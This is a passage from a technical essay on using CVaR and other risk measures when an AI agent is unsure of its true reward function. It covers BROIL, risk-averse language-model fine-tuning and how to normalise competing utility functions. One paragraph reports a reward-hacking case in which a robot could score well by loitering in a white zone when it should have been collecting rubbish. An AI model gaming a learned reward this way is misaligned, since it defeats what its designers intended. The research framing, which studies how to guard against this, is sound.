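This is the dual form of conditional value at risk. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor between 0 and 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the largest factor is 20, so for Bold the adversary can raise the probability of U3 from 0.03 to 0.60. It puts the remaining 0.40 on U2, the next worst. These are the weights that gave −592.

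If a plan meets a CVaR floor at ε = 5%, its expected utility meets the same floor under any probabilities in which no candidate utility function is more than 20 times as probable as the agent believes. This helps interpret ε when the uncertainty is about values. Nobody will ever observe how often U3 turns out to be the right utility function, so "the worst 5% of cases" doesn't describe an observable frequency. A designer may find it easier to say how wrong the agent's posterior could be.

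In the running example, moving one percentage point of probability from U1 to U3 made an expected-utility agent switch from Bold to Moderate. The agent with a CVaR floor of −20 is much less sensitive to such shifts. Moderate never scores below −20, so it meets the floor whatever the probabilities are, and Bold would meet it only if the probability of U3 fell below about 0.2%.

The protection is limited because it is proportional to the agent's own probabilities. A candidate with a probability of one in a million can rise at most twentyfold, to one in 50,000, and would have to score about −1,000,000 to lower a plan's CVaR by 20. A utility function that the agent has never considered has zero probability and therefore no influence.

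### Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning

BROIL, a method by Brown and colleagues, is the clearest application of CVaR to uncertainty about values. Their α is the probability outside the tail, so ε = 1 − α, and their α = 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05. Other authors use α for the tail probability itself.

The method starts by sampling N reward functions from the agent's prior or posterior and giving each probability 1/N. When the samples came from demonstrations, Brown and colleagues scaled each reward function's weights to unit length. This scaling does not change the best plan for each reward function, but it affects a CVaR taken across several.

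The next step replaces the plan with its occupancy frequencies. For each state and action, the occupancy u(s,a) is the expected number of times that the plan takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A plan's expected return under reward function Rᵢ is then the sum of Rᵢ(s,a)·u(s,a) over all states and actions, or Rᵢ·u for short. This is a linear function of u, although the return is a complicated function of the action probabilities themselves. The occupancies must be non-negative and must balance. For every state, the total discounted time that the agent spends there equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states:

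Σₐ u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′,a′)·u(s′,a′),

where p₀ is the starting distribution, γ is the discount factor and P gives the transition probabilities.

BROIL then chooses the occupancies u, the cutoff c and one shortfall zᵢ for each sampled reward function to maximise

λ Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ·u + (1 − λ) [ c − (1/ε) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ],

subject to the balance equations and to zᵢ ≥ c − Rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0. The bracket is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Everything is linear, so a standard linear program finds the best plan in polynomial time. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. To recover the plan, the agent divides each u(s,a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking that action there.

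The weight λ runs from 0, where only CVaR counts, to 1, where only the mean counts. In the running example with ε = 0.05, the selected plan is Cautious for λ below about 0.31, Moderate from there to about 0.985, and Bold above that. Brown and colleagues include the mean because an agent that considers only improbable cases can behave absurdly, like an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

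The absolute version of the score uses the plan's expected return. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, so its tail consists of the candidates under which the agent does worst compared with the demonstrator. The two versions can select different plans. At ε = 0.05 and λ = 0, the absolute version picks Cautious in the running example. If a demonstrator had followed Moderate, Bold would score 40, 30 and −980 relative to her, and Cautious would score −55, 15 and 25. Their CVaRs would be −576 and −55, while Moderate's would be 0, so the agent would copy the demonstrator. The baseline-regret version therefore counts doing very little as a risk when a competent demonstrator has shown that more is possible.

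Brown and colleagues first tested the absolute version on a maintenance problem with no demonstrations. A factory has many machines, each in one of four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace the machine's parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set ε = 0.01.

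The agent never replaced anything with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate settings gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR. Randomising makes sense here because a factory with many machines can repair a fraction of them, so its actual result is roughly the average that nested application relies on. This justification does not apply to an agent that acts only once.

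The second test used a small grid of white and red cells, each colour with an unknown cost. In the only demonstration, someone reached the exit through white cells. This showed that white was probably better than red, but not how bad red was, and gave no guidance for the top right corner, where the shortest route to the exit crossed red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and set ε = 0.05.

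The plan for the mean reward function took the shortcut. The baseline-regret version with λ = 0 avoided red, since the demonstrator had never entered it and any reward function that heavily penalized red would leave the agent's return far below hers. The absolute version with λ = 0 crossed one red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and the longer route used more of them. Both plans are as cautious as the method allows, but they differ on whether to enter unfamiliar ground, so choosing a baseline means deciding which risks to guard against.

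Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans against an adversary. But Brown and colleagues scored all the plans on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, because the experiment had no single true reward function. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not how the agent would fare if the posterior were wrong. They write that the method "does not guarantee safety", since it protects only against the agent's uncertainty about what it has learned. They add that the resulting plan may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour.

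*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) illustrates the dependence on beliefs. It describes a related method that repeatedly samples N reward functions and improves the plan on the k worst of them, so its tail is also over reward functions. The beliefs come from an ensemble of neural networks. If one action had the same reward throughout training, all the networks predict that reward for it everywhere, including in unfamiliar situations. Their predictions for the other actions differ in those situations, so the agent falls back on the action with the constant reward. The agent thus learns a fallback plan without a designer specifying it, but only if the networks' predictions do differ in unfamiliar situations.

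### Learning by trial and error

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. The agent runs its current plan, records the trajectories and scores each one under all N reward functions. To find the cutoff, it only has to try the N average scores, because the formula is piecewise linear and peaks at one of them. It then adjusts the plan by policy gradient, which makes actions more probable when they lead to better results. In this adjustment, each reward function has weight pᵢλ, plus pᵢ(1 − λ)/ε if it is in the tail. The agent does more scoring than in ordinary reinforcement learning but needs no more experience.

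In one navigation task, crossing a grey area was worth 5 points on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot went straight across at high values of λ and took the long way round at low values. However, the plan for λ = 0 was worse than the plan for λ = 0.2 on both the mean and CVaR. Training on the tail alone was unstable, and replacing CVaR with a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

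The method also protected against a form of reward hacking. In a rubbish-collecting task, the robot learned from three comparisons between demonstrations. The goal was to pick up rubbish, but the preferred demonstrations also spent more time in a white zone. The mean reward function gave the two about equal weight, so a robot could score well by staying in the zone. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white zone, so a plan had to collect rubbish to do tolerably well under them. The robust agent collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods. In the Atari game Boxing, the robust agent scored 23.9, and no other method exceeded 1.7.

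These differences are large, but Javed and colleagues report both results for the best value of λ, and the Boxing result rests on three training runs. The best λ for collecting rubbish, 0.8, is more risk-averse than it sounds. With ε = 0.05, it gives a reward function in the tail six times as much weight, relative to its probability, as one outside it.

### Preference learning and language models

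More recent work applies CVaR to systems that learn from human comparisons. Much of it protects only against bad luck under a single goal, not against having the wrong goal.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues train a language model on its lowest-scoring completions to make rare toxic outputs rarer. They argue that a limit on average harmfulness is too weak because good completions can offset bad ones. Their method starts with the whole batch and gradually discards the better completions, so the model learns from successes before it concentrates on failures. In their tests, the improvement over ordinary training was largest for the riskiest prompts. But a single fixed reward model scores every completion, so the tail covers variation in outcomes and not in utility functions. If the reward model wrongly gives a harmful completion a high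 score, that completion never enters the tail.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the tail over responses and lets users adjust the level of risk after training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply a risk measure repeatedly, or "nested", at each successive token, mainly to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The preference data implicitly define a single reward function, so this tail is over outcomes too. Outside language models, *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a risk measure to a posterior over how the world works, but the reward function is known.

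Xu and colleagues' method comes closer to value uncertainty. They note that people compare some trajectories much less often than others, so a trajectory can rank highly on very little evidence. Their reward model outputs a distribution for the reward at each step, with a prior that reflects how many comparisons each trajectory received. The agent maximises the CVaR of its total return. This is a pooled application of CVaR, since the returns combine uncertainty about rewards with randomness in the environment.

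In a simulated walking task with a hazardous area, the average reward over the worst tenth of episodes was −2215 with this method and −2635 without CVaR. Mean reward over all episodes was slightly lower with CVaR, at −1896 compared with −1768. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and found fewer harmful responses, as judged by GPT-4o, to prompts from 14 categories of harm. In the robot tasks, the researchers made the hazardous areas physically unpredictable, which also led to fewer comparisons there, so the results cannot separate caution due to uncertainty about values from caution due to randomness in outcomes.

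Sampling rewards independently at each step can also understate uncertainty about the goal. If each of 100 steps has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the errors largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 10. But if the agent has the wrong reward function, it may make the same error at every step, and the total then has a standard deviation of 100. BROIL avoids this problem by sampling whole reward functions and scoring the entire plan under each.

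Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, address uncertainty about the reward itself, but one response at a time. They replace a response's uncertain reward r with

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, if r is normally distributed, the result is μ − σ²/(2β). This is the entropic risk measure, and it too amounts to an adversary who revises the probabilities. CVaR limits how much the adversary can multiply any one probability. The entropic measure sets no such limit but charges for the overall change. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as the sturdier choice when the reward distribution has heavy tails.

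Applying this kind of pessimism to each response separately makes it stricter than BROIL's. Suppose one reward function gives a low score to the model's answer to one question, and another gives a low score to its answer to a second question. Both answers then get a low value, although no single reward function scores both low. The worst-case rule had the same effect when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the minimum separately at each step.

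Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use the same entropic measure to choose among a language model's draft answers, applying it to the distribution of different people's ratings for each answer. Their method can also cap the gap between an answer's mean rating and its entropic value, which rules out answers that some people like and others strongly dislike. They state that their approach is not equivalent to CVaR. It also addresses a different question, because people who disagree may all be right about what they want, whereas an agent's candidate utility functions are competing hypotheses about one correct utility function.

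### Estimating the tail from samples

An agent rarely has its exact posterior, so it estimates CVaR from samples, few of which fall in the tail. BROIL's maintenance test used the worst 1% of 2,000 reward functions, or 20. Ensembles in language-model training usually have three to ten reward models. With ten equally weighted models, CVaR at any ε up to 0.10 is the lowest score, so an engineer who sets ε = 0.05 is unintentionally using the worst-case rule.

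*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) compares how reliably VaR and CVaR identify the better of two actions. The first action's rewards followed Student's t-distribution with four, three or two degrees of freedom. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution, especially when the degrees of freedom are few. The second action's rewards had the same distribution plus a fixed bonus of between 5% and 25% of the size of the risk measure being tested. The decision maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each action and picked the one with the higher estimated VaR or CVaR at a tail level of 10%. Over 10,000 trials, the decision maker picked the better action more often with VaR than with CVaR, and the gap grew as the tails became fatter. CVaR did worse even though its bonus was larger in absolute terms, because the bonus was a percentage and CVaR was further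 from zero than VaR.

CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR because a few extreme samples can dominate the average of a tail but hardly move a quantile. In the running example, the estimate of Bold's CVaR has a standard error of about 250 with 200 samples from the posterior and about 78 with 2,000, while the estimate of its VaR would almost always be exactly 20. But the VaR is easy to estimate because it leaves out the catastrophe, which is what the agent most needs to know about Bold.

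The two actions in the experiment also differed only by a constant, so VaR and CVaR ranked them the same way, and the experiment compared only how much data each measure needed. The result therefore favours VaR where the tails of the available plans have similar shapes. It does not apply to a choice like the one between Bold and Moderate, which the two measures rank differently even with perfect information. Ruan and colleagues also report that their own planning method, which combines the mean with VaR, did better than BROIL on mean return and on VaR at 5%, 10% and 15%. The advantage on VaR is not very surprising, because their method maximises VaR and BROIL does not.

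An agent that samples from its own posterior can often reduce the error by drawing more samples, though this takes more computing time. Drawing more samples is harder when each one is a separately trained reward model, or when each evaluation requires running the whole system. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that a single run of a language-model workflow takes several model calls, and proposes allocating the budget to the steps whose uncertainty most affects the tail.

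Using CVaR instead of expected utility doesn't change how plans rank if they all have the same maximum score M and each falls short of it with probability below ε. The tail then contains every failure plus some of the successes, and CVaR equals M − (M − μ)/ε, which rises with the mean μ. For example, a plan that scores 100 with probability 0.97 and −1000 otherwise has a mean of 67 and a CVaR at 5% of −560. If a designer wants CVaR to rank such plans differently from the mean, ε has to be smaller than the probability of the failures.

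## Zero points and units for comparing utility functions

The running example has assumed that a point under U1 is worth as much as a point under U3, and that zero means the same thing under both. The candidates themselves don't support either assumption, because each one's unit and zero point are arbitrary. For example, U3 and U3 divided by 100 describe the same preferences. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr explains that decision theorists generally regard comparisons of the levels, differences or ratios of two such functions as meaningless. A rule such as "utility must not fall below −20" therefore has no meaning across several candidates until someone puts them on a common scale.

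### Rescaling one candidate

Suppose the designer divides every score under U3 by 100. Bold now scores −10 under U3 instead of −1000, and its CVaR at ε = 0.05 becomes

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2,

up from −592. With a floor of −20 on CVaR, the agent used to reject Bold and choose Moderate. Now Bold passes easily and has the highest expected utility, 91.1, so the agent chooses it. No preference or probability has changed.

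Moving the zero point can also change which plan has the highest CVaR. If the designer instead adds 1000 to every original score under U3, each plan's expected utility rises by 30, so the ranking by expected utility stays the same. But the CVaRs become 8 for Bold, −10 for Moderate and 5 for Cautious, so an agent that maximised CVaR would switch from Cautious to Bold.

A chance constraint avoids both problems if each candidate Uᵢ has its own threshold tᵢ instead of a single shared t. When the designer rescales or shifts a candidate, its threshold changes in the same way, so the same plans violate the constraint. The designer only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable results under each candidate, which is less than the other rules require.

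| Rule | What the designer must settle |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint alone, Roy's rule | A threshold within each candidate |
| Expected utility, largest regret | A common unit |
| Telser's rule | A threshold within each candidate and a common unit |
| Worst-case rule, Kataoka's rule | Which of two scores under different candidates is higher |
| CVaR | A common zero point and a common unit |

The chance constraint requires so little information because it doesn't depend on how severe a failure is. A rule that takes severity into account requires a way to compare a disaster under one candidate utility function with a disappointment under another.

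The advantage is smaller in practice, because a chance constraint usually leaves several plans and the agent still needs a way to choose among them. In the example, only Bold and Cautious satisfy the constraint at t = 0 and ε = 0.05. Bold has the higher expected utility on the original scale, but Cautious does if the designer multiplies U3 by 3. The thresholds also have to mark results that are about equally unacceptable across the candidate utility functions. A candidate utility function with a probability above ε can block every plan if no plan meets its threshold.

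### Choosing a zero point

One way to set a zero point is to score every plan as a gain or loss relative to a baseline, such as the status quo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a baseline for their worst-case planning because their reward functions are weighted sums of features. Each function gives a feature a different weight, so measuring the feature from a different origin, such as height above sea level instead of above the floor, adds a different constant to each function.

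They give the example of a choice between two actions. If an engineer encodes the features so that they are all zero for the second action, that action scores zero under every reward function. The worst-case rule then selects it unless the first action scores above zero under every reward function. They also prove that shifting the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so more evidence about the designer's goal would not help.

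They tested three reference points:

- Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely.
- Setting the average features from training to zero makes it fall back on behaving as it would have in training.
- Subtracting a quantity that reflects the total reward available under each function favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under all of them. The quantity is a smoothed version of the best achievable score, so this is close to measuring regret.

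The training average worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The running example is just as sensitive to the choice of scale. The table gives each plan's CVaR at ε = 0.05 under several scales, some of which change the unit as well as the zero point. Bold has the highest expected utility in every row.

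| Scale | Bold | Moderate | Cautious | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −592 | −16 | 5 | Cautious |
| Zero at Cautious | −597 | −21 | 0 | Cautious |
| Zero at Moderate | −576 | 0 | −55 | Moderate |
| Zero at Bold | 0 | −40 | −95 | Bold |
| Zero at each candidate's best plan (regret) | −603 | −40 | −95 | Moderate |
| Equal ranges, zero at each candidate's worst plan | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Bold |
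| Equal variances, zero at each candidate's mean | −0.39 | −1.22 | −1.28 | Bold |
| Equal variances, zero at Cautious | −0.80 | −1.22 | 0 | Cautious |

This method favours whichever plan serves as the baseline. The baseline scores zero under every candidate utility function, so its CVaR is zero, and another plan can beat it only by improving on it, on average, over that other plan's worst 5% of cases. This biases the choice towards inaction if the baseline is the fallback plan, and towards imitation if it is a demonstrator's plan.

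The bias can also favour recklessness. If the agent takes over a system already following Bold and treats that status quo as zero, switching to Moderate looks like the risky choice. Moderate would avoid a loss of 980 under U3, but this counts as a gain and so falls outside the tail. The tail consists of results under U1, where Moderate is 40 points worse than Bold.

The bias is milder if the designer sets a floor on CVaR instead of maximising it. With the fallback plan as zero, a floor of −25 allows Moderate, and expected utility then selects it. The floor also has a fairly clear meaning. In its worst 5% of cases, the agent may not do much worse than the fallback on average. This seems the best use of a baseline, provided the fallback is acceptable under every candidate.

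The absolute and baseline-regret versions of BROIL differ only in their zero points, and Brown and colleagues compared their returns across the same posterior. The absolute version's returns varied less across the sampled reward functions. The baseline-regret version's returns followed the demonstrator's more closely, and were low where the demonstrator's were low. Brown and colleagues note that earlier work in reinforcement learning found regret more appropriate when a good baseline plan is available.

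Measuring regret against the best plan under each candidate utility function avoids favouring any one plan. It also counts Cautious's missed gain of 95 under U1 as a loss, which removes the bias towards inaction. However, regret depends on which plans are on the list. For example, adding a plan worth 2000 under U1 and −100,000 under the other two candidates raises every other plan's regret under U1 to at least 1900. The agent would never choose the added plan, but minimising CVaR of regret now selects Bold instead of Moderate.

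Regret also needs a common unit, and candidate utility functions with large values influence it most. Dividing U3 by 100 reduces Bold's CVaR of regret from 603 to about 6, which again makes Bold the choice.

### Giving each candidate an equal say

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Averaging over theories requires a common unit, and in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) try to derive one from the shape of each theory's utility function. Range normalisation, proposed by Ted Lockhart, makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and his coauthors prefer variance normalisation, which makes the variance across options the same. They judge these methods by a principle of "equal say", which holds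 that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions.

They argue that range normalisation gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two categories. Their example is Sophie, who gives 1% probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She gives the rest to a form of utilitarianism whose best possible result is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony on the second. So Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

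Their main argument for variance is geometric. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the functions that are indifferent between all options form a straight line. A function on that line has no influence, so a function's distance from the line is a natural measure of its influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. Other distance measures give other normalisations, such as range normalisation if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. They accept that this argument alone doesn't settle the matter.

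Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. They require that a tiny increase in any theory's probability improve the decision by the same amount, measured on that theory's own normalised scale. They prove that only variance normalisation satisfies this.

Equal say fits poorly with a tail limit. It is meant to stop an improbable theory with enormous stakes from determining every choice, whereas a tail limit deliberately gives such a theory more weight than its probability. In the running example, range normalisation counts Bold's loss of about 1000 points under U3 the same as a loss of 30 points under U2. Bold then has both the highest mean and the highest CVaR. Variance normalisation has the same effect when each candidate's mean is zero, so both methods remove most of what the tail limit was meant to detect.

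MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also leave the zero point open because it makes no difference to expected value, but it does affect CVaR. The last two rows of the table use the same units, yet moving the zero point from each candidate's mean to the fallback plan changes the choice from Bold to Cautious.

### Which options should count?

Range and variance depend on the set of options. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan that scores −10,000 under U1 and U2 and 5 under U3. With range normalisation, the differences among the original plans shrink to almost zero under U1 and U2, and the plan with the highest expected utility changes from Bold to Moderate, even though the fourth plan is a terrible choice.

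In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong notes that every method of this kind has the same weakness. He compares several of them over the full set of plans an agent could follow and finds, to his surprise, that range normalisation has the best formal properties. Unlike the variance, the range is unaffected by duplicate plans.

Variance can even depend on irrelevant information. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and the agent sees the colour before it acts. Its possible plans now include ones that respond differently to the two colours. If every plan gets equal weight, the choices for the two colours are independent and partly average out, which halves the variance from that situation. Variance normalisation then scales up a candidate utility function whose stakes all lie in that situation by a further factor of about 1.4. Armstrong still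 has doubts about range normalisation, because it is unclear why the worst result an agent could deliberately cause should affect an ordinary decision.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, weighting each decision by the agent's initial probability of facing it. Normalising within each decision can produce cycles, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also prevents any decision from mattering more to one theory than to another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that some theories have no best or worst possible option, so their range is undefined and their variance may be too. Weighting options by probability can avoid the problem with variance, but he finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on the probabilities it started with.

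Gustafsson's main objection is that normalising within each decision can lead to a plan that is worse according to every theory. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and the agent will soon learn something that raises the probability of one of them to 0.6. The agent will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 on the theory that gained support and 1 on the other.

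With only two options, range and variance normalisation both give the two theories equal stakes, so the agent always follows the more probable theory and takes the partisan option. If the first theory is true, the evidence will favour it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The plan has the same expected value if the second theory is true, whereas always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both.

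An AI system that chooses a complete plan in advance could avoid this result by normalising over whole plans at the start. Gustafsson replies that the agent's later choices would then depend on options that are no longer available.

### Using what the candidates have in common

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject all methods that use only the shape of a utility function, at least as accounts of how theories really compare. For example, two forms of utilitarianism might agree about humans, but only the second counts animals. If an animal's life is worth half a human's, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. The natural comparison gives the 100 human lives the same value on both theories. Range normalisation, with an empty world as the worst option, makes those lives worth only a fifth as much on the second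 theory as on the first.

Brown and colleagues scale reward weights to unit length, which has a similar problem. Suppose candidate A deducts one point per metre travelled and one per scratch on the furniture, while candidate B deducts only the point per scratch. If an engineer records distance in kilometres instead of metres, A's weight on distance rises from 1 to 1000. Scaling to unit length then shrinks A, relative to B, about 700 times more than before.

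Another approach is to use something the candidates agree on as the unit. Carr describes Jacob Ross's proposal to equate the difference between two outcomes that the theories do not dispute. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, more modestly looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to allow comparison. This seems promising for reward functions that describe one person's wants. In the lava example, the candidates could agree on how much worse it is to cross grass than dirt. That would supply a unit even if they disagreed enormously about lava.

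The choice of shared unit can still let one candidate dominate. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes Brian Hedden's example of a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. If one unit of total wellbeing equals one unit of average wellbeing, an agent would have to adopt the policy unless it was more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests giving one dollar the same value under every candidate, but a candidate that places very little value on money would then need a huge scale factor. The commenter considers a broad basket of resources a safer unit.

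Carr also proposes assigning probabilities directly to how good each option really is, without using theories. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Aboodi replies that the agent still has to justify those value comparisons.

### Treating the scale as uncertain

*Moral Uncertainty* also argues that two theories can rank all gambles identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Thomas, for example, used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equal. He might have concluded that animals matter more than he thought, or that humans matter less. Either conclusion leads to the same choices if he is certain of it, but the two affect his choices differently when he is also unsure about other theories.

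On this view, U3 and U3 divided by 100 are separate hypotheses, and the agent can give each a probability. If it splits U3's probability of 0.03 equally between them, Bold's CVaR at ε = 0.05 is −295, compared with about twice that on the original scale alone and 2 on the smaller scale alone. Bold's CVaR falls below the floor of −20 once more than about 4% of U3's probability goes to the original scale. The largest scale with non-negligible probability will therefore tend to determine the result.

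Observing people's choices does little to help the agent choose between scales, because the formula for inferring utilities from choices includes utility only multiplied by β, the person's reliability. Someone who consistently picks one option may care about it a great deal, or may care only slightly but rarely make mistakes. Unless the agent has independent evidence about β, the probability it gives each scale comes mostly from its prior.

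## Arguments for and against caution beyond expected utility

Even with a common scale, a designer has to decide whether the agent should be more cautious than expected utility already makes it. Maximizing expected utility can already favor caution. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the human a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole dose to either patient therefore has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 73.5. An expected-utility agent splits the dose, even though one of the other options would be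 slightly better whichever view is right.

The dispute is about going further than this and giving bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities.

### The case for stopping at expected utility

The argument against extra caution has four premises:

1. Each candidate utility function already reflects how bad a result is and how much risk of it is worth taking.
2. On a common scale, a point under one candidate is worth a point under another.
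3. An agent should treat uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts.
4. The right way to treat uncertainty about facts is to maximise expected utility.

If all four are true, a rule that gives extra weight to Bold's score of −1000 counts the same loss twice.

The second premise depends on how the designer chose the scale. The first holds by construction if the utilities come from choices between gambles, but they often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that utility could be any increasing function of how good an outcome is, so an outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility. The training data for a reward model usually compare one definite answer with another and contain no evidence about gambles. Its scores may therefore measure only how good an answer is, and the designer still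 has to add an attitude to risk. But the natural way to add it is to curve each candidate utility function, which doesn't require a separate rule.

MacAskill and Ord mainly defend the third premise. They hold that when theories allow comparisons, an agent should maximise expected choice-worthiness, which is the average strength of the reasons for an option across the theories the agent finds plausible. They think it arbitrary to use a special decision rule for uncertainty about values when nobody uses one for uncertainty about biology. They also answer a possible objection, that it makes no sense to speak of the chances of moral truths because such truths are necessary. The 1000th digit of π is also necessary, they reply, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

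MacAskill and Ord also imagine a diner who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it might be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering. They find this implication bizarre.

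They don't defend the fourth premise. They would accept giving bad outcomes extra weight under uncertainty about values if and only if doing so is right under uncertainty about facts. They therefore argue against special caution under uncertainty about values, but leave open how cautious an agent should be in general.

### Continuity and independence

The usual defence of the fourth premise relies on axioms of rational choice. Arzac noted that chance constraints conflict with two of these axioms, continuity and independence, and small examples show the problems this causes.

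Continuity requires that if an agent should not choose an option, a very slight change in the probabilities does not alter that. Suppose the threshold is 0 and ε is 0.05. Plan A scores 100 except under one candidate utility function, where it scores −1, and plan B scores 1 under every candidate. If that one candidate has a probability of 0.05, A meets the constraint and has an expected utility of 94.95, so the agent should not choose B. If the probability is 0.0501, the constraint forbids A and the agent has to choose B, which lowers its expected utility by almost 94 points. Few posteriors are accurate to the fourth decimal place, so sampling noise could easily determine which plan the agent chooses.

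A floor on CVaR causes similar jumps, as any hard limit does. An agent avoids these jumps if it maximises CVaR, or BROIL's weighted sum of CVaR and the mean, because CVaR changes gradually with the probabilities. But CVaR violates the independence axiom, which implies that a score shared by two plans should not affect the choice between them. Suppose that ε is 0.10 and that plans X and Y both score s under candidate C.

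| Plan | Candidate A (0.90) | Candidate B (0.05) | Candidate C (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 0 | s |
| Y | 10 | 10 | s |

If s is 100, the worst tenth for X consists equally of its 0 under B and its 30 under A, so X has a CVaR of 15, compared with 10 for Y. If s is −100, the worst tenth for X consists equally of s and its 0 under B, so X has a CVaR of −50, compared with −45 for Y. The agent switches from X to Y because of a score that is the same for both plans, even though X's expected utility is 17.5 higher in either case.

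The result is stranger if X scores −99 under C and Y scores −100. The agent would choose X if it knew C was right or if it knew C was wrong, but it chooses Y when it doesn't know. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, and it can give the agent a reason to avoid learning whether C is right.

Defenders of caution reply that sensible people choose this way too. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe the best-known case, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice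 and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both preferences. The axiom therefore describes people badly, but this doesn't show that an AI system should copy them.

An agent can also be cautious without letting shared scores affect its choice. With the entropic measure that Hahami and colleagues apply to uncertain rewards, candidate C would add the same term to both plans' totals, so s would never change the choice. If the agent applies that measure in nested form, it can still prefer a coin toss between two plans to either plan, which independence also rules out.

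### Treating luck and value uncertainty alike

The choice between pooled and nested application also matters because maximising pooled CVaR can select a plan with lower expected utility under every candidate. Suppose an agent must choose between the earlier gamble, worth 20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1 under every candidate, and Cautious, which is always worth 5. The gamble has an expected utility of 8 under every candidate, but its pooled CVaR at ε = 0.05 is −100, so an agent that maximises pooled CVaR chooses Cautious.

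The ex ante Pareto principle in economics is an argument against caution beyond expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it says roughly that an agent should choose one option over another if every person has better prospects under the first. Here the candidate utility functions take the place of the people.

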